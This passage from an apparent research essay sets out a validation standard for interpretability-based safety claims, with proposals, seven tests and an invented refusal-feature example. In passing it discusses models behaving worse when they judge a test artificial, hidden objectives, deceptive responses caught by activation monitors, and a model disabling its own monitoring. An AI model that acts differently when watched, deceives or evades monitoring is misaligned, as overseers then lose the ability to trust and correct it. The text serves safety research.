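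In this case, treating a scenario as artificial was associated with worse behaviour, the opposite of the pattern in Sonnet 4.5's honeypots. Abdelnabi and Salem likewise warn that reasoning models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences. An evaluator who finds signs of test awareness therefore cannot assume that the model will behave worse in real use, or that an attack during a test is harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

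A false alarm has costs too. A developer might delay a useful model, add safeguards that block legitimate work, or discard sound test results. If a false alarm costs A and false reassurance costs R, acting on a warning has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real problem exceeds

A / (A + R).

If false reassurance is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a precaution is justified when the probability of a problem exceeds 10%. Evidence that falls well short of establishing a mechanism can therefore justify a modest precaution, such as building more realistic tests after the Sonnet 4.5 study. Removing a safeguard because a feature is inactive would require much stronger evidence, enough to put the probability of a problem below 10%.

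False alarms matter more when a developer monitors many conversations. Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor detects 90% of these but flags 1% of harmless transcripts. It would flag about 112 transcripts for every real case it found. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models to monitoring misalignment that is not stated in models' outputs. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves investigators less text to check a warning against.

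## A validation standard for safety claims about model internals

Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding when a claim about a model's internals is reliable enough to act on. Four recent proposals each supply part of one. These proposals and the known problems of baselines, residuals and joint effects together suggest seven tests for such a claim.

### Four proposals

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a readable program with one step for each part of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The explanation must then meet four conditions, called axioms, on all but a small share ε of inputs:

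- After any number of steps, the program's symbols match the network's translated activations.
- Each step also gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's actual state.
- Replacing the network's first few parts with the program's first few steps leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing any single part with its step leaves the output unchanged.

The conditions on sequences do not follow from those on single steps, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on half of them.

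Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that decides whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies a logical formula. In their explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check the formula against particular assignments. They wrote two sets of rules for these neurons, a simple one and a more flexible one based on decision trees. The table shows upper confidence limits for the error rates.

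| Rules for the neurons | Wrong about the neurons' states | Change the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A researcher who compared only outputs would choose the simple rules, although they describe the neurons less accurately.

Palumbo and colleagues think the four conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. The results depend on how researchers divide the network, which inputs they use and which states they count as equal. For example, an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 matched perfectly when the researchers counted states with the same downstream effects as equal. When they instead rounded one component's values to one decimal place, the match failed completely.

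Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics. They want each abstract to state whether the paper's claim is causal and, if it is, to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the identification assumptions in a numbered section and, for each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what would count against it. It should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the list would include the assumption that replacing activations does not switch on a parallel circuit.

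Lin and Liu audited 30 papers and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on the coding rule, used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. An audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no dedicated section, although six papers discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not treat the counts as estimates for the whole field. Even a paper that states its assumptions clearly can be wrong about them.

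*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) requires descriptions of the parts to combine into a description of the whole. The paper points out that this is too weak by itself, because someone could describe every part as "a mathematical function". It therefore also requires each description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a stated tolerance. Among the explanations that qualify, it prefers the shortest.

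They focus on dividing a model into parts and leave describing and validating the parts to others. Their condition covers interventions only if researchers measure the reconstruction error on altered states as well as ordinary ones. They also write that accurate descriptions of the parts necessarily recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true of exact descriptions, but the work on axioms shows that small errors in many parts can add up.

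Barez and colleagues propose the broadest framework. It covers agreement with ablations and the share of a behaviour that an explanation accounts for, and adds three dimensions. Stability means getting the same findings with different random seeds, settings and paraphrases. Causal validity depends on how much of the behaviour disappears when the identified components are removed, how much remains when only those components are active, and whether removing them affects other behaviours. Human interpretability includes whether people predict the model's outputs better with the explanation than without it.

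Barez and colleagues want researchers to report their results on all five dimensions, even when unfavourable. They acknowledge that the pass marks may be arbitrary and that the full evaluation may be impractical for large studies. The framework also does not specify which combinations of components to remove, and two incompatible explanations could both score well.

### Seven tests in order

The table starts with the tests that take the least work, so that a weak claim can fail before anyone runs the more demanding ones. A claim that fails may still be true in a narrower form.

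| Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and the intervention it concerns | No result of the intervention would count against it |
| 2. Name the baseline and path, and report results under reasonable alternatives | The conclusion depends on a choice that the question does not settle |
| 3. Report the residual | The residual could contain a different mechanism that would change the conclusion |
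| 4. Run the method on a control where the claim should be false | The control gives a similar result |
| 5. Predict single and joint interventions before running them | The results fall outside the stated tolerance |
| 6. Compare a rival explanation | The rival predicts the results equally well |
| 7. Repeat on new inputs | The predictions hold only for the original inputs |

A vague claim can leave unclear which intervention it concerns. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict whether a model refuses a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. A finding that a particular change would have made the model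 refuse one prompt that tricked it applies only to that prompt, and none of these results identifies "the refusal mechanism".

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% used language that readers could take to claim more than the evidence supported. AI models coded the claims, with some human checks, and the coding counted common verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims. The result therefore measures the risk of misreading more than what the papers' researchers believed.

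Different results under two baselines do not always count against a claim. If the research question specifies one baseline, the result under the other answers a different question. If it specifies neither, researchers should report both results, as economists should report results for both reference groups. Researchers should also report the residual. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, so the model may also produce the same output by another route.

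A control can be a randomised network, a model that lacks the flaw in question, or shuffled evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), a study of 60 cases, used a shuffled control that paired cases with internal evidence that did not belong to them. It found that an auditor could read a passage correctly and still cite internal evidence from another case. It also found that broad feature labels could look relevant to a policy without supporting the specific obligation or exception at issue.

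Researchers need to make their predictions before the intervention because they can otherwise try several ablation values or layer ranges and report the one that fits. The predictions should also cover interventions on combinations of components that might replace one another. A useful prediction gives a direction, a size and a tolerance, such as "removing both features will lower the margin by 6 to 8".

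A successful prediction is weaker evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends asking whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, a test that Solow's close fit failed. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies similar caution to attention heads. Researchers can find that a head matters to a behaviour, decode information from it and reverse its ablation, and may still be wrong about its role.

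New inputs should separate properties that always occurred together in the original data, such as harm and computer security in a study where every harmful prompt is about security.

### An invented example

The model, features and numbers here are invented. A model refuses a request to write malware. Researchers measure its refusal margin, which is the logit for starting a refusal minus the logit for starting to comply. They find a feature, F, and claim that it detects malicious intent and causes the refusal.

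| Request | Refusal margin | F's direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Malware request | +4 | 6.2 |
| Average ordinary request | −6 | 0 |
| Average permitted security question | −1 | 5.3 |

The margin on the malware request is 10 points higher than on an ordinary request, and F accounts for 6.2 of those points, or 62%. The margin is only 5 points higher than on a permitted security question, and F accounts for 0.9 of those, or 18%. In both comparisons, F's contribution and the remaining contributions add up exactly to the difference. F contributes almost as much on permitted security questions as on the malware request, so it may respond mainly to the topic of security.

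The researchers then remove F by setting it to its average value on ordinary requests, which is zero. If this lowered the margin by F's full contribution of 6.2, the margin would be −2.2 and the model would comply. Instead the margin falls by 0.5, or 5% of the original 10-point difference, and the model still refuses. The other contributions must have risen by 5.7 in total, through backups, a change in normalisation or both.

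Removing F together with a second feature, G, lowers the margin by 8 points, or 80% of the difference. The margin is now −4, so the model complies. The researchers cannot yet tell whether F and G back each other up, because they have not removed G alone. The table shows two possibilities.

| Features removed | Fall if F and G back each other up | Fall if G is responsible for most of the refusal |
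|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F and G | 8 | 8 |
| G | 0.5 | 7.8 |

G could be responsible for most of the refusal if it activates both F and the components that replace F. Removing F as well as G would then add only 0.2 to the fall. The measurements so far fit both possibilities, so the large joint effect is not evidence that F matters.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| F contributed 62% of the difference from ordinary requests | Survives, with the baseline stated |
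| Removing F would undo 62% of the difference | Fails, because removing it undoes 5% |
| F detects malicious intent | Unsupported, because F is almost as active on permitted security questions |
| F plays no part in the refusal | Undecided until researchers remove G alone |
| F and G back each other up | Undecided for the same reason |
| Removing F and G makes the model comply with this request | Survives, for this replacement value |
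| F and G are the model's mechanism for refusing harmful requests | Unsupported, because the evidence concerns one request |

The last claim would need several more experiments. As a control, the researchers could remove random pairs of features that are as active as F and G. If removing these pairs also lowered the margin by about 8, the joint effect would not be specific to F and G. To test whether both features instead respond to security as a topic, the researchers could remove F and G during harmful requests about other topics, such as poison. If the model still refused, the claim would have to be limited to security.

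### How much evidence each use needs

A decomposition with a stated baseline and residual is enough to suggest a hypothesis. Feature F meets this standard because its high share gave the researchers a reason to investigate it. If the hypothesis is wrong, they lose some time.

A monitor needs to predict which cases are harmful, but it doesn't need a complete mechanism to do so. Its developer needs to know how often it misses a harmful case or raises a false alarm. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites tests in which simple classifiers of a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. These results are useful for a monitor even if nobody knows whether the model uses the information the classifiers detect. The developer still has to repeat the tests on the kinds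 of conversation the monitor will see. In the invented example, F would be a poor monitor for malicious requests because it would also respond to permitted security questions.

Clearing a model for release because it has no hidden objective requires much more. A model with a hidden objective can behave the same way in tests as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu therefore argue that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, although such tests are often adequate for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability. They also think interpretability is not yet mature enough to rule one out alone.

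They propose a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether a prompt should trigger the behaviour
- an experiment that identifies components whose ablation weakens the behaviour
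- a comparison showing that the relevant direction or circuit appeared during safety training.

Before the evaluation, an independent body sets minimum scores. The classifier, for instance, must rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. An outside verifier then tries to reproduce each result on secure hardware and publishes the outcome, even if the attempt fails.

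This would be a stronger check than a developer's own account, but it does not compare the explanation with a rival. All three kinds of evidence could favour a feature that tracks the topic of biology instead of harmful intent, unless the test prompts separate the two. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a result can be reproducible without being the correct explanation. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must prove rather than accept weaker evidence.

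A release decision also depends on how far a result extends beyond the test. The external review of DeepMind's safety case examined behavioural evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked certain abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. The evidence on situational awareness moderately supported the claim that current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours in the test suite, but only weakly supported the claim that they lack basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. Evidence from model internals has the same gap between what a test shows and what it implies about deployment.

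Even within the tested range, rare failures are hard to exclude. If an explanation makes n correct predictions on independent inputs and no wrong ones, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Researchers therefore need about 300 correct predictions with no errors to support an error rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to support one below 1 in 10,000. These limits apply only to inputs of the same kind as those tested.

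*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evidence should be independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and cover enough of the relevant cases. Recency matters because further training can change a mechanism. The paper lists attribution mapping as a method for explaining why behaviour is safe or unsafe. An attribution map can suggest such an explanation but needs support from interventions before it can justify a release.

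### Objections

The amount of computation required is a serious objection to testing every combination of components. Fifty features have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a circuit may contain many more features. Researchers can test the combinations that would matter under a rival explanation, but they may miss others. Secure hardware also limits which experiments verifiers can reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu think that verifiers could already reproduce classifiers and smaller ablation experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full experiments on models with 405 billion or more are still infeasible.

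Despite the objection, researchers should still name a baseline and report a residual, because doing so takes almost no effort. Palumbo and colleagues also found that their conditions take little effort to check because the inputs need no labels, although someone must first write the program that explains the network. To learn only how a model behaves near a particular input, running it on nearby inputs may take less work than explaining it.

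The lack of ground truth is harder to overcome. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Small networks with known mechanisms and models with deliberate flaws help only if methods that work on them also work on other networks. The seven tests can therefore refute an explanation of a large model but cannot prove one. For example, removing F was enough to refute the prediction of a 6.2-point fall, without knowledge of the true mechanism.

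An intervention can also push a model into a state that it never reaches in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Some of these changes are harmless because later parts of the network are not affected by them. Others activate hidden pathways that the model does not normally use but that still produce the expected output, so an experiment can seem to confirm a false explanation.

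*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, tries to detect such cases. It records a component's normal activations, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a replacement activation a lies from them:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].

By default, the library flags any replacement with D above 2. That threshold is too low for most components, because normally distributed activations with d dimensions typically have a distance of about √d. With 64 dimensions this is 8, so the check would flag almost every ordinary activation. Researchers could instead set the threshold using ordinary activations left out of the estimate.

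The library classifies a flagged replacement as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. But a correct explanation may also predict a large effect, so effect size alone cannot show that a replacement is harmful. A better check is to repeat the experiment with activations from real prompts. In the invented example, the researchers could set F and G to the values they take together on a permitted security question. If the model still refused, the 80% effect might depend on an unnatural state, or the two features might not distinguish permitted requests from harmful ones.

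This objection applies to claims about how a model normally works. It is weaker when the claim is about the intervention itself. If a developer plans to suppress a feature in a deployed model, the effect of suppressing it is what matters, even if the model would never reach that state by itself.

The last objection is that useful predictions matter more than finding a unique mechanism. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this view in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* in December 2025, when it gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It now judges methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It concluded that it had learned little from these scores about whether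 the features were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from the features would work better on unfamiliar data and finding it largely false.

This is a good argument for tests that an explanation can fail, and it holds for hypotheses and monitors, but the team's main example shows the argument's limit. The team concludes from Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model "did in fact show" misalignment about 8% of the time. That was the altered model's rate, and it applies to the ordinary model only if the experiment's identification assumption holds.

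Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. A developer doesn't need to choose between two rival explanations if they give the same predictions for every situation in which people will use the model. If their predictions differ for a situation that nobody can safely test, such as a real opportunity for the model to disable its own monitoring, the developer needs evidence that distinguishes the explanations before relying on either.
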